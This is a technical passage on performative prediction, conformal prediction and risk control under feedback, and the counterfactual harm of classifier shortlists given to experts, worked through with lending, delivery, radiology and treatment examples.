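Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss. In the bank's case $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which is less than $\gamma/\beta = 1$, so retraining converges.

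Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models. For this bank the bound is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.4, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the bound isn't much help.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved with a constructed example that the stable model can even be the worst one available. We can get the same result for the bank by making borrowers slightly more sensitive to the forecast, with $p = 0.2 + 0.6\theta$. The deployed loss becomes $0.2 + 0.2\,\theta(1-\theta)$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.5$. That is also the only stable forecast, and retraining still converges to it. Its loss is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of either 0 or 1.

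Both forecasts are optimal, but 20% of borrowers default when the bank forecasts 0 and 80% default when it forecasts 1. The losses are equal because squared loss measures only prediction error, so a bank can predict well by charging rates that make most of its borrowers default. Performative optimality is therefore worth pursuing only if the loss includes what the bank and its borrowers care about.

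To find the optimal model, the bank has to anticipate how borrowers will respond. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map, then minimizing the deployed loss that the estimate implies. In the original example, the bank could randomly assign borrowers to forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 and observe default rates of 35% and 45%. The line through these points is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$, but the bank would be relying on it well outside the range of forecasts it had tested.

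The lender could instead test a forecast of 0. With about 80 borrowers in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between default rates of 20% and 40%, provided that the groups don't affect each other. To have the same chance of detecting the difference in squared loss, 0.20 against 0.24, it would need about 830 borrowers in each group.

### Stability from low regret

Retraining may never settle if people respond abruptly to forecasts. Suppose a branch assigns an adviser to every borrower when the forecast chance of default is at least 50%, and the advisers prevent all defaults. Below 50%, there are no advisers and everyone defaults. Retraining would then change a high forecast to 0% and a low one to 100%. No forecast is stable, so the bank would alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

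In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by letting the bank choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no fixed model has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that any deterministic algorithm with guaranteed low regret generates such a mixture, however the population responds. If the algorithm deploys $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ and the bank then picks among them with equal probability, its expected loss exceeds that of the best fixed model on the mixture's data by at most $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$.

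The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed model $\theta'$:

1. The mixture's expected excess loss over $\theta'$ is the average of $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta_t) - \ell(z;\theta')]$ over the $T$ rounds.
2. In each round, the algorithm fixes $\theta_t$ before the outcome $z_t$ arrives from $D(\theta_t)$. The observed difference $\ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \ell(z_t;\theta')$ therefore equals its expected value plus an error that averages zero, given everything that happened before.
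3. The regret guarantee limits the sum of the observed differences to $\mathrm{Regret}_T$.
4. Taking expectations removes the errors, which leaves $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$.

The argument never uses $D(\theta')$, the data that the alternative would have produced. It therefore needs no assumption about the population, but it also can't establish that the mixture has the lowest deployed loss.

In the original example, the bank could set each forecast to the average of all past outcomes. With squared loss, this method's regret is at most $\ln T + 1$, so after 1,000 loans the mixture is stable to within 0.008, and more loans would reduce this further. But the forecasts approach 0.4, where the deployed loss is 0.04 higher than with a forecast of 0, and more loans don't reduce that gap. In the long run, the bank has a regret of −0.16 per loan against the forecast of 0 and a policy regret of +0.04 per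 loan.

Forecasts based on the average of past outcomes also settle at the branch with the advisers. They soon alternate between exactly 50% and slightly less, so half of the borrowers default and the loss approaches 0.25. Farina and Perdomo use a similar example to show that a stable mixture can also be optimal, since no forecast has a deployed loss below 0.25. But always forecasting 50% would have produced the same loss with no defaults.

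Abrupt responses occur in practice. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools that found a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several lenders that share a market, and to data that depend on every model deployed so far, as when borrowers' debts build up over years. The second extension guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the actual sequence of models produced. They leave open which conditions would make stable models optimal too.

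### Coverage at the stable model

A lender may want a prediction set for each applicant as well as a single forecast. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study sets that have the right coverage under the data distribution that a stable model $f^*$ produces. They argue that this is the relevant distribution because operators keep retraining until their systems stabilize.

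Their results depend on a sensitivity $L$, defined by

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(D(f), D(g)\bigr) \le L\, d(f,g).$$

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance between two models is $d$. In the bank's original example, moving the forecast by 0.1 changes the default probability by 0.05, so $L$ is 0.5.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also give an example in which a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. A loan changes a person's probability of default by $\lambda$. Moving the threshold affects only people with scores between the old and new values. If the density of applicants is at most $B$ at any score, then $L = \lambda B$. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, $L$ is 0.1. If the scores are packed five times as densely near the threshold, $L$ is 0.5.

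This example assumes the bank can observe outcomes on both sides of the threshold. A real lender often knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, which is another failure of positivity.

Suppose retraining has produced a model $\hat f$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the stable model $f^*$. The bank fixes $\hat f$, collects fresh data under it and calibrates prediction sets on those data. Calibration ensures coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under $D(\hat f)$. Switching to $D(f^*)$ changes the probability of a miss by at most $L\epsilon$, so the transfer theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1 - \alpha - L\epsilon$ at the stable model. For example, at a forecast of 0.36 the default rate is 38%, compared with 40% at the stable forecast, so the bank loses at most 2 percentage points of coverage.

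The first half of this argument puts no limit on $L$. A bank that keeps using $\hat f$ already has 90% coverage on average for its next applicant, as long as the response to $\hat f$ doesn't change and the prediction sets don't affect lending. It needs the rest of the theorem only for a guarantee about a stable model that it hasn't deployed.

### How feedback raises the cost of data

Weak feedback still makes the stable point harder to estimate. If the default rate is $a + L\theta$ when the forecast is $\theta$, the stable forecast is $a/(1-L)$. An error of 0.01 in $a$ then moves the stable forecast by 0.02 when $L = 0.5$ and by 0.1 when $L = 0.9$. Since halving a statistical error takes about four times as much data, the data requirement grows like $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 times the amount needed without feedback at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times at $L = 0.9$.

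Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case unless it issues sets containing every outcome. They also give a retraining method that matches this growth up to logarithmic factors when the loss is well behaved. Without that assumption, their guarantee requires an amount of data that grows like $1/(1-L)^3$, which is about 1,000 times as much at $L = 0.9$ as at $L = 0$.

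When $L \ge 1$, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee both coverage at the stable model and informative sets in every environment. The proof uses two populations, one with a default rate slightly above the forecast and the other with a rate slightly below it, except near 0% and 100%.

With a gap of 0.05 percentage points and a forecast of 30%, the two populations have default rates of 30.05% and 29.95%. Over 1,000 loans, the expected number of defaults differs by one, while the standard deviation of that number is about 14. However, the stable default rates are 99.95% and 0.05%. A useful prediction set would have to be "default" for the first population and "repay" for the second, and the bank can't tell which population it has.

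This is a worst-case result, so a particular market with $L \ge 1$ may still be manageable. In the example above, retraining from 30% would take about 1,400 rounds to reach the stable default rate of 99.95%, even with perfect data, so coverage at the stable point has little practical use for the bank.

The value of $L$ also depends on the units of the credit score. If the bank measured scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the density of applicants per point would be a hundredth as large, and so would $L$, even if nobody changed their behavior. The boundary at $L = 1$ is meaningful for a model that forecasts a probability, because retraining sets the forecast equal to the observed rate. For a score threshold, the bank would also need to know how far retraining moves the threshold when the data change.

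### Tests with credit data

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their retraining method on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, with simulated applicants who adjusted their features in response to the model. The target was 90% coverage. As the adjustments grew stronger, the coverage of sets calibrated on the old data fell well below 90%. The retraining method kept coverage close to the target, but its intervals became much wider.

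The comparison method used no data from after deployment, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reaching a stable model from the benefit of calibrating on recent data.

Their simpler simulations provide numbers for the data cost. They varied $L$ from 0 to 0.7 and recorded how many observations the method needed before its miss rate was within 2 percentage points of the target. The results fit the formula

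$$n \approx \frac{107}{(1-L)^2} + 97.$$

By this formula, the method needs about 200 observations without feedback and 525 at $L = 0.5$. The number grows by a factor of 2.6 rather than 4 because part of the requirement doesn't depend on feedback.

They also simulated the two nearly identical populations at $L = 1$. With 5,000 observations or more, the method failed every time, almost always by issuing a set that contained both outcomes. It failed in only about 74% of runs with 500 observations, where a larger gap between the populations sometimes let the method identify the right one.

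### A bound on the misses that occurred

Adaptive conformal inference places no limit on $L$. Its long-run bound would keep a lender's miss rate close to its 10% target, no matter how strongly borrowers responded.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. With a default rate near 30%, the lender could issue the set "repay" for a third of its loans and "repay or default" for the rest. That would give a 10% miss rate without identifying the population, but two thirds of the sets would be uninformative. The bound also applies to the loans the lender actually made, not those it would make at a stable model.

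The realized bound lets a lender promise an auditor that about 10% of its prediction sets will miss over the year. To make a promise about the chance of a miss on the next application after retraining has settled, the lender needs a result like that of Mahrous and Di Pietro, which relies on an assumption about $L$. Neither result helps the lender choose a model. For example, if the default probability is $0.2 + 0.6\theta$, a lender can have perfect coverage at the stable forecast of 0.5, even though that forecast has the highest deployed loss of any.

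### Loosening a threshold step by step

A lender may care more about keeping losses acceptable while its model is changing than about reaching a stable model. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust a threshold $\lambda$ so that every value they deploy has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$ on the data it produces. In their credit example, a high threshold sends most applications to human review, and lowering it allows more to be approved automatically.

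The method starts with a threshold that causes no loss, such as reviewing everything. It deploys that threshold and collects $n$ cases. The next threshold is the lowest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\hat R_n(\lambda) + c + \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \le \alpha.$$

The first term is the average loss that $\lambda$ would have had on the latest data, and $c$ allows for sampling error. The last term allows for people's response to the change, and the user has to set $\tau$ to at least the largest possible shift in the loss distribution per unit change in the threshold. The process stops when the next step would be too small to matter. With probability $1-\delta$, every deployed threshold keeps the risk within the limit, and the final threshold's risk is within a chosen margin of that limit.

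The same idea applies to the delivery company whose vans slowed each other down on the shortcut, again with a limit of 5% late. Suppose the company knew that each extra percentage point of shortcut use could raise the share of shortcut vans that run late by at most one percentage point. If it never planned to use the shortcut for more than 30% of trips, it could set $\tau = 0.3$.

Ignoring sampling error, the share would rise from 10% to 14.3%, then 15.5%, then 15.9%. It would approach 16%, where exactly 5% of vans are late, without exceeding it. With $\tau = 0$, the first step would raise the share to 21%, the same value that reweighting the log gave.

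Li and colleagues tested the method on a version of the same credit dataset in which half of the applicants had a serious delinquency. The loss was the share of all applicants who were approved automatically and then became delinquent, and the limit was 0.3. This limit is loose because it allows automatic approval for up to 60% of the delinquent applicants.

In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for automatic approval. The method used 2,000 cases per round and allowed a 10% chance of failure. It kept the risk within the limit when $\tau$ met the theoretical requirement, which a value of 1.38 satisfied. The final risk also stayed within the limit for some smaller values of $\tau$, including 0.5.

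A second test used a more realistic delinquency rate of 6.4% and random costs for each delinquency. With so few delinquencies, a limit on the average loss would mean little, so Li and colleagues limited the average of the worst 10% of losses to 0.25. This required 10,000 cases per round.

Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling this kind of risk does not in general ensure coverage. However, Li and colleagues' framework includes a loss that is 1 when a prediction set misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and the expected value of that loss is the miss rate. Their proof assumes that the loss changes continuously with the threshold, though they say it extends to losses that jump.

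In the main credit test, applicants changed how risky they looked, but not whether they became delinquent. The method also allows for loans that cause defaults, provided that $\tau$ is large enough to cover that effect. Li and colleagues could check their value of $\tau$ because they had programmed the applicants' response. A real lender would have to estimate it from domain knowledge, or from trials that assign different thresholds at random and last long enough for any extra defaults to occur.

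## Experts helped by a shortlist of labels, and whom it harms

A radiologist has to choose among 16 possible diagnoses for a scan, and a classifier (software that scores each possible label) narrows them to three. The shortlist changes only the radiologist's answer, not the patient's disease, whereas a bank's interest rate changes who defaults. A randomized trial can therefore measure how much the shortlist improves accuracy on average, but not how many patients got a wrong diagnosis because of it.

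Suppose experts are right in 70 of 100 cases alone and in 80 with the system. Let $h$ be the number of answers that the system spoils, meaning cases that the expert would get right alone and wrong with the system. Let $g$ be the number of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

$$70 - h + g = 80,$$

so $g = h + 10$. The experts get only 30 cases wrong alone, so $g$ is at most 30 and $h$ is at most 20. The system may have corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 20. In general, if accuracy is $p$ alone and $q$ with the system, the share $H$ of spoiled answers satisfies

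$$\max(0,\; p-q) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \min(p,\; 1-q).$$

As with the clinic's two rosters, a larger trial doesn't narrow this range. Having each expert label every case twice wouldn't settle it either, because an expert who has already labeled a scan may remember it.

Splitting the cases into groups can lower the maximum number of correct answers that the system could have spoiled. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are very hard, and experts get 2 of them right alone and 6 with the system. On the other 80 cases, they get 68 right alone and 74 with the system. The system can have spoiled at most 2 answers in the first group and 6 in the second, so the maximum falls from 20 to 8.

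### A causal model of the expert's answer

Straitouri and colleagues study systems in which the expert has to pick a label from the shortlist, so the expert doesn't need to be good at judging when to overrule it.

The list always contains the label with the highest score, plus every other label that scores at least $1-\lambda$. If the four best scores are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a list of one label and $\lambda = 0.8$ a list of two. At $\lambda = 1$ the list contains every label, so the expert is effectively working alone.

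The structural causal model treats the expert's answer as a fixed function of three inputs: the expert's own characteristics, the process that produced the image and its true label, and the list. If we keep the first two the same and change only the list, the model gives exactly one answer for each possible list, including lists the expert never saw.

Counterfactual harm is the probability that the expert is right alone and would have been wrong with the list:

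$$H(\lambda) = P\bigl(\hat Y_{\text{alone}} = Y \text{ and } \hat Y_\lambda \ne Y\bigr),$$

where $Y$ is the true label, $\hat Y_{\text{alone}}$ is the expert's answer alone and $\hat Y_\lambda$ is the answer with the list. This belongs on the top rung of the ladder of causation, because it combines two answers of which we observe only one.

Suppose a scan's true diagnosis is on the list, half of all experts get it right alone, and half get it right with the list. If the same experts are right both times, the harm is zero. If the list makes every expert who was right go wrong and every expert who was wrong go right, the harm for this scan is 50%. No data on either set of answers can distinguish the two cases.

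### Two monotonicity assumptions

The stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, applies to each individual expert. If an expert would find the true label on a long list, the same expert would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. A list can then spoil an answer only by leaving out the true label, and the harm becomes

$$H(\lambda) = P\bigl(\hat Y_{\text{alone}} = Y \text{ and } Y \notin C_\lambda(X)\bigr),$$

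where $C_\lambda(X)$ is the list for image $X$. We can calculate this from experts' answers on their own, together with the lists that the classifier would have produced.

No experiment can test the assumption, and exceptions are easy to imagine. A radiologist choosing among all 16 diagnoses might correctly say pneumonia without considering tuberculosis. A list of just those two could draw the radiologist's attention to tuberculosis and change the answer. Straitouri and colleagues themselves advise caution about using this formula when the stakes are high.

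Interventional monotonicity is weaker because it compares averages. For each image, the share of experts who succeed must be at least as high with the shorter list, as long as that list contains the true label. Researchers can test this by giving different experts different lists. It allows the scan on which half of the experts succeed either way, so it can't identify the harm, but it does give a range:

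$$P(\hat Y_{\text{alone}} = Y,\, Y \notin C_\lambda) \;\le\; H(\lambda) \;\le\; P(\hat Y_{\text{alone}} = Y,\, Y \notin C_\lambda) + P(\hat Y_{\text{alone}} \ne Y,\, Y \in C_\lambda).$$

For the 100 cases, suppose the lists and the experts' answers compare as follows:

| | Right alone | Wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| True label on the list | 67 | 28 |
| True label missing | 3 | 2 |

Under the stronger assumption, the system spoils exactly 3 answers. Under the weaker one, it spoils between 3 and 31.

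The lower limit holds without either assumption. An expert who has to choose from the list can't be right when the true label isn't on it, so those 3 answers are certain to be wrong.

A system can't spoil more answers than experts get wrong when using it. In the 95 cases where the list contains the true label, the weaker assumption implies that experts make no more errors with the list than the 28 they make alone, so the list spoils at most 28 answers. Adding the 3 answers it certainly spoils gives an upper limit of 31.

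A trial of the system gives a tighter limit. If experts get 80 of 100 cases right with the system, they get 20 wrong. The list forces 5 of those errors by omitting the true label, which leaves 15, so the system spoils at most $3 + 15 = 18$ answers. This calculation doesn't assume monotonicity, but it requires running the system first.

### Which lists to permit

A longer list leaves out fewer true labels, so under the stronger assumption the harm cannot increase as $\lambda$ rises. Conformal risk control, the batch rule that chooses a setting from calibration cases, therefore applies. A case counts as a loss if the expert alone was right and the list omits that answer. Straitouri and colleagues permit every $\lambda$ at or above the smallest one that passes the rule with a harm limit of $\alpha$. With 999 unaided answers and a limit of 1%, $\lambda$ passes if its lists would have omitted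 at most 9 correct answers. As before, the limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

The weaker assumption makes the choice harder. As the lists grow, they omit fewer labels that experts had right but contain more labels that experts had wrong, so the first part of the upper limit falls and the second rises. The method splits $\alpha$ between the two parts and controls each separately, which gives a lowest and a highest permitted $\lambda$. If the lowest is above the highest, no list qualifies.

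### Tests with noisy photographs

Straitouri and colleagues used two datasets of people labeling photographs that researchers had distorted with noise. There were 16 labels, such as bear, bottle and truck. In the first dataset, ImageNet16H, 145 people working without lists gave 32,431 answers. The images came from 1,200 original photographs, each at four noise levels. The tests left out the noisiest level, at which people did poorly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for five classifiers:

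| Noise level | People alone | VGG19 | DenseNet161 | GoogleNet | ResNet152 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| 95 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| 110 | 77.1 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 69.1 |

Nobody in this dataset had used a list, so the researchers relied on a statistical model to estimate how accurate people would have been with one. They calibrated on 10% of the images, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

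Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list caused some harm. At the highest noise level, the most accurate lists caused harm close to 1%, and a 1% limit excluded them. At the two lower noise levels, the trade-off between accuracy and harm was minimal. The method usually kept harm within the limit but often rejected acceptable lists. This happened less with larger calibration sets.

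The weaker assumption gave an upper limit on harm of about 23% for VGG19 at the highest noise level, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The limit was the same even at $\lambda = 1$, where the list contains every label and can't harm anyone, because it counts every error that people make alone. An operator who relied only on the testable assumption therefore couldn't promise to keep harm below 5%, or even below 20%.

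We can also use this figure to work out the harm at the other extreme, where the list has one label and the person repeats the classifier's answer. The upper limit equals people's own error rate, plus the share of images where the list omits the correct label and people alone were right, minus the share where the list omits it and people alone were wrong. Since the limit is about the same as people's own error rate, these two shares must be about equal. VGG19 was wrong on 15.4% of images, so people alone must have been right on about half of those.

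A one-label list would thus turn roughly 8 answers in 100 from right to wrong and about 15 from wrong to right, raising accuracy from 77.1% to 84.6%. The most accurate lists were somewhat longer. They at least matched that accuracy and did much less harm, and a trade-off between accuracy and harm appeared only when lists grew longer still.

In the second dataset, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers using VGG19's lists on the images with the highest noise level. Their accuracy differed somewhat from the statistical model's estimates but followed the same trend. This dataset also supported the weaker assumption. When the lists contained the true label, people did better with shorter ones, provided that the images weren't too easy. But the assumption concerns each image separately, and Straitouri and colleagues had to group images of similar difficulty because about 160 answers per image, spread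 over up to 16 lists, were too few to test it on individual images.

Neither dataset includes professional diagnoses, and the definition of harm counts all errors equally. Mistaking a bottle for a clock matters less than missing a tumor, so a clinical system would need to weight errors by severity.

### Harm in cases where the system was used

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm from the opposite starting point. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its harm is 10%, while treatment 1 has a harm of zero.

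They measure harm against a default action, which is no treatment. The harm to a patient is how much better off the patient would have been under the default, or zero if the default would have been no better. Benefit is the reverse, and the average gain from an action equals its average benefit minus its average harm. This gain is $30 - 0 = 30$ percentage points for treatment 1 and $40 - 10 = 30$ for treatment 2.

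A trial of either treatment against no treatment would find recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without, which are consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 0 to 20%. The harm rates of 0 and 10% come from a description of how the treatments work, which a hospital rarely has. The choice of default also matters. A placebo may be a suitable default for judging a drug, and standard clinical practice for judging alleged negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default utility to the causal model.

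When applied to shortlists, the definition of harm used by Richens and colleagues compares the answer an expert gave using the system with the answer the expert would have given alone. Straitouri and colleagues instead start with an answer the expert gave alone and consider what the expert would have answered using the system. They argue that the first approach requires deploying the system, and possibly causing harm, to estimate the harm.

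Averaged over the same experts and cases, the two definitions give the same number, because both count the cases in which the expert is right alone and wrong with the list. They differ in which diagnoses are on record. A hospital with a log of unaided diagnoses can run the classifier on the old scans, without showing anyone the lists, and count the correct diagnoses that the lists would have ruled out. After deployment, the hospital can tell from its log that the expert was wrong whenever the list omitted the true diagnosis, but not whether the expert would have been right alone.

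A hospital that has to decide before deployment therefore needs unaided answers, which are easiest to collect while everyone still works without lists. These answers give a lower bound on the harm, or its exact size if the stronger assumption holds. They can go out of date, because radiologists who have used shortlists for a year may have become worse at working alone, much as the clinic's patients lost the habit of keeping a diary. The framework assumes that cases and experts' answers come from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover this change.

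When an expert using the system gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, the patient can ask the question Richens and colleagues pose, which is whether they would have fared better without the system. If the list contained the right diagnosis, the answer depends on what that expert would have said alone, which nobody recorded.

### Losses that depend on every potential outcome

A hospital could include harm in the loss instead of limiting it separately. It might count 1 for each wrong answer and an extra 1 if the expert would have been right without the system, because it considers causing an error worse than failing to prevent one. In the 100 cases, the total loss would then be 30 for experts working alone and $20 + h$ for experts using the system. Since $20 + h$ could be anywhere from 20 to 40, the trial can no longer show which is better.

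Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, determine which losses of this type allow a comparison from data. A standard loss depends on the decision and its realized outcome, whereas a counterfactual loss can depend on the outcomes under every possible decision. They assume positivity and no hidden confounders. The data then determine the difference in expected loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive:

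$$\ell(d;\, y_0, \dots, y_{K-1}) = \varpi(y_0, \dots, y_{K-1}) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \omega_k(d, y_k).$$

Here $d$ is the decision and $y_k$ is the outcome under decision $k$. Each term $\omega_k$ involves only one potential outcome, and we can estimate from data how common each outcome is under each decision. The term $\varpi$ can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare two policies.

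With two decisions and answers that are either right or wrong, there is a simple test. For each type of case, we write down how much more the hospital loses by using the system than by leaving the expert alone:

| Type of case | Errors count equally | Spoiled answers count double |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong either way | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected by the system | −1 | −1 |
| Spoiled by the system | 1 | 2 |

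The loss is additive if the first two rows have the same sum as the last two. This holds in the middle column, where both sums are 0, but not in the right-hand column, where the sums are 0 and 1.

Some counterfactual losses pass the test. For example, the hospital could assign a small loss $c$ each time it uses the system on a case the expert would have got right alone, whether or not the system leads the expert to a wrong answer. These losses total $70c$, which the hospital can calculate from the experts' unaided accuracy.

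But this loss ranks policies the same way as a standard loss that gives a credit of $c$ for each right answer made without the system. The system's disadvantage is $70c$ under both losses. Koch and Imai prove that, with two decisions, every additive counterfactual loss has a standard loss that ranks all policies identically, so including counterfactuals gives the hospital no new way to rank policies.

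With three or more decisions, a loss that includes what would have happened under other decisions can rank the options in a way that no standard loss can. In the paper's example, a judge can release a defendant, release the defendant under supervision, or detain the defendant until trial, which is assumed to prevent any crime. The judge wants to count a loss for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. A standard loss depends only on the decision made and its actual outcome, so it can't do this directly, since detention always has the same outcome. If the only options were release and detention, the judge could instead lower the loss for release whenever the person commits no crime. With supervision as a third option, that change would also favor release over supervision, and no standard loss gives the intended ranking in every population.

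Koch and Imai also show that when outcomes are either good or bad, every counterfactual loss becomes additive if the decisions have a fixed order in which each does at least as well as the one before it for every individual. For shortlists, assuming that the system never does worse than the expert alone would rule out the harm we want to measure. Counterfactual monotonicity instead gives a separate order for each of two groups of cases. An expert does at least as well with the list as without it if the list contains the true label, and no better if it doesn't. The calibration records show which group each case belongs to, so the harm can be computed.

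### Whether individual counterfactuals should count

A patient about to have a scan has a 70% chance of a correct diagnosis without the system and an 80% chance with it, no matter how many correct diagnoses the system turns into wrong ones. This is a good reason to judge the system by realized outcomes alone. The hospital would compare expected outcomes under each policy and ignore how each patient's outcome would have differed between them.

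Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test assumptions about them, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Koch and Imai describe his approach to decisions as using only the separate distribution of outcomes under each action. Shafer (2001), in *Comments on “Estimating Causal Effects” by Maldonado and Greenland*, also rejects counterfactuals as a foundation for causal inference. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, still defends a decision-theoretic alternative.

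Avoiding harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose treatment 2 cured 82% of patients and killed 18%, so that its harm was 9%. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the expected utility. With a multiple of 1, treatment 2 would score $0.82 - 0.09 = 0.73$, compared with 0.80 for treatment 1. A doctor who followed this score would choose treatment 1, and two more patients in every hundred would die.

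Their defense is that it matters why a patient died. With the original figures, both treatments have the same death rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because under treatment 2 the doctor causes some of the deaths. This seems persuasive as a way to break ties, but it is harder to accept when the less harmful treatment saves fewer people and nobody can identify the patients it spared.

Koch and Imai cite a treatment that has the same average benefit for men and women but is safe for women and harmful for men, a difference that comparing averages would miss. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), which they wrote with Tomasz Strzalecki, defends counterfactual losses against the charge of incoherence. It shows that preferences based on such losses satisfy a generalized form of the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (anyone who prefers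 A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A standard loss requires the further axiom that outcomes which didn't happen are irrelevant. Rejecting this axiom isn't irrational, but someone who rejects it still can't calculate a loss that counts spoiled answers double.

Pearl (2000), in *Comment*, answered Dawid by pointing out that scientific laws also cover values nobody has observed. Ohm's law, for example, states that the ratio of voltage to current in a resistor is the same for every current. The comparison supports counterfactual claims that follow from a well-tested law. An engineer can check the law's prediction by applying a new current to the same resistor. We have no comparable law for how a radiologist responds to a shortlist, and the same radiologist can't diagnose the same scan afresh.

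This objection applies less to the harm from omitted labels. If a radiologist diagnosed a scan correctly alone and the list omits that diagnosis, we know the answer with the list would have been wrong, because the radiologist would have had to choose from the list. A hospital could prevent these errors by letting experts answer outside the list. Accuracy would then depend on experts knowing when to overrule the list, and if it still misled some of them, we could no longer tell which ones from their unaided answers.
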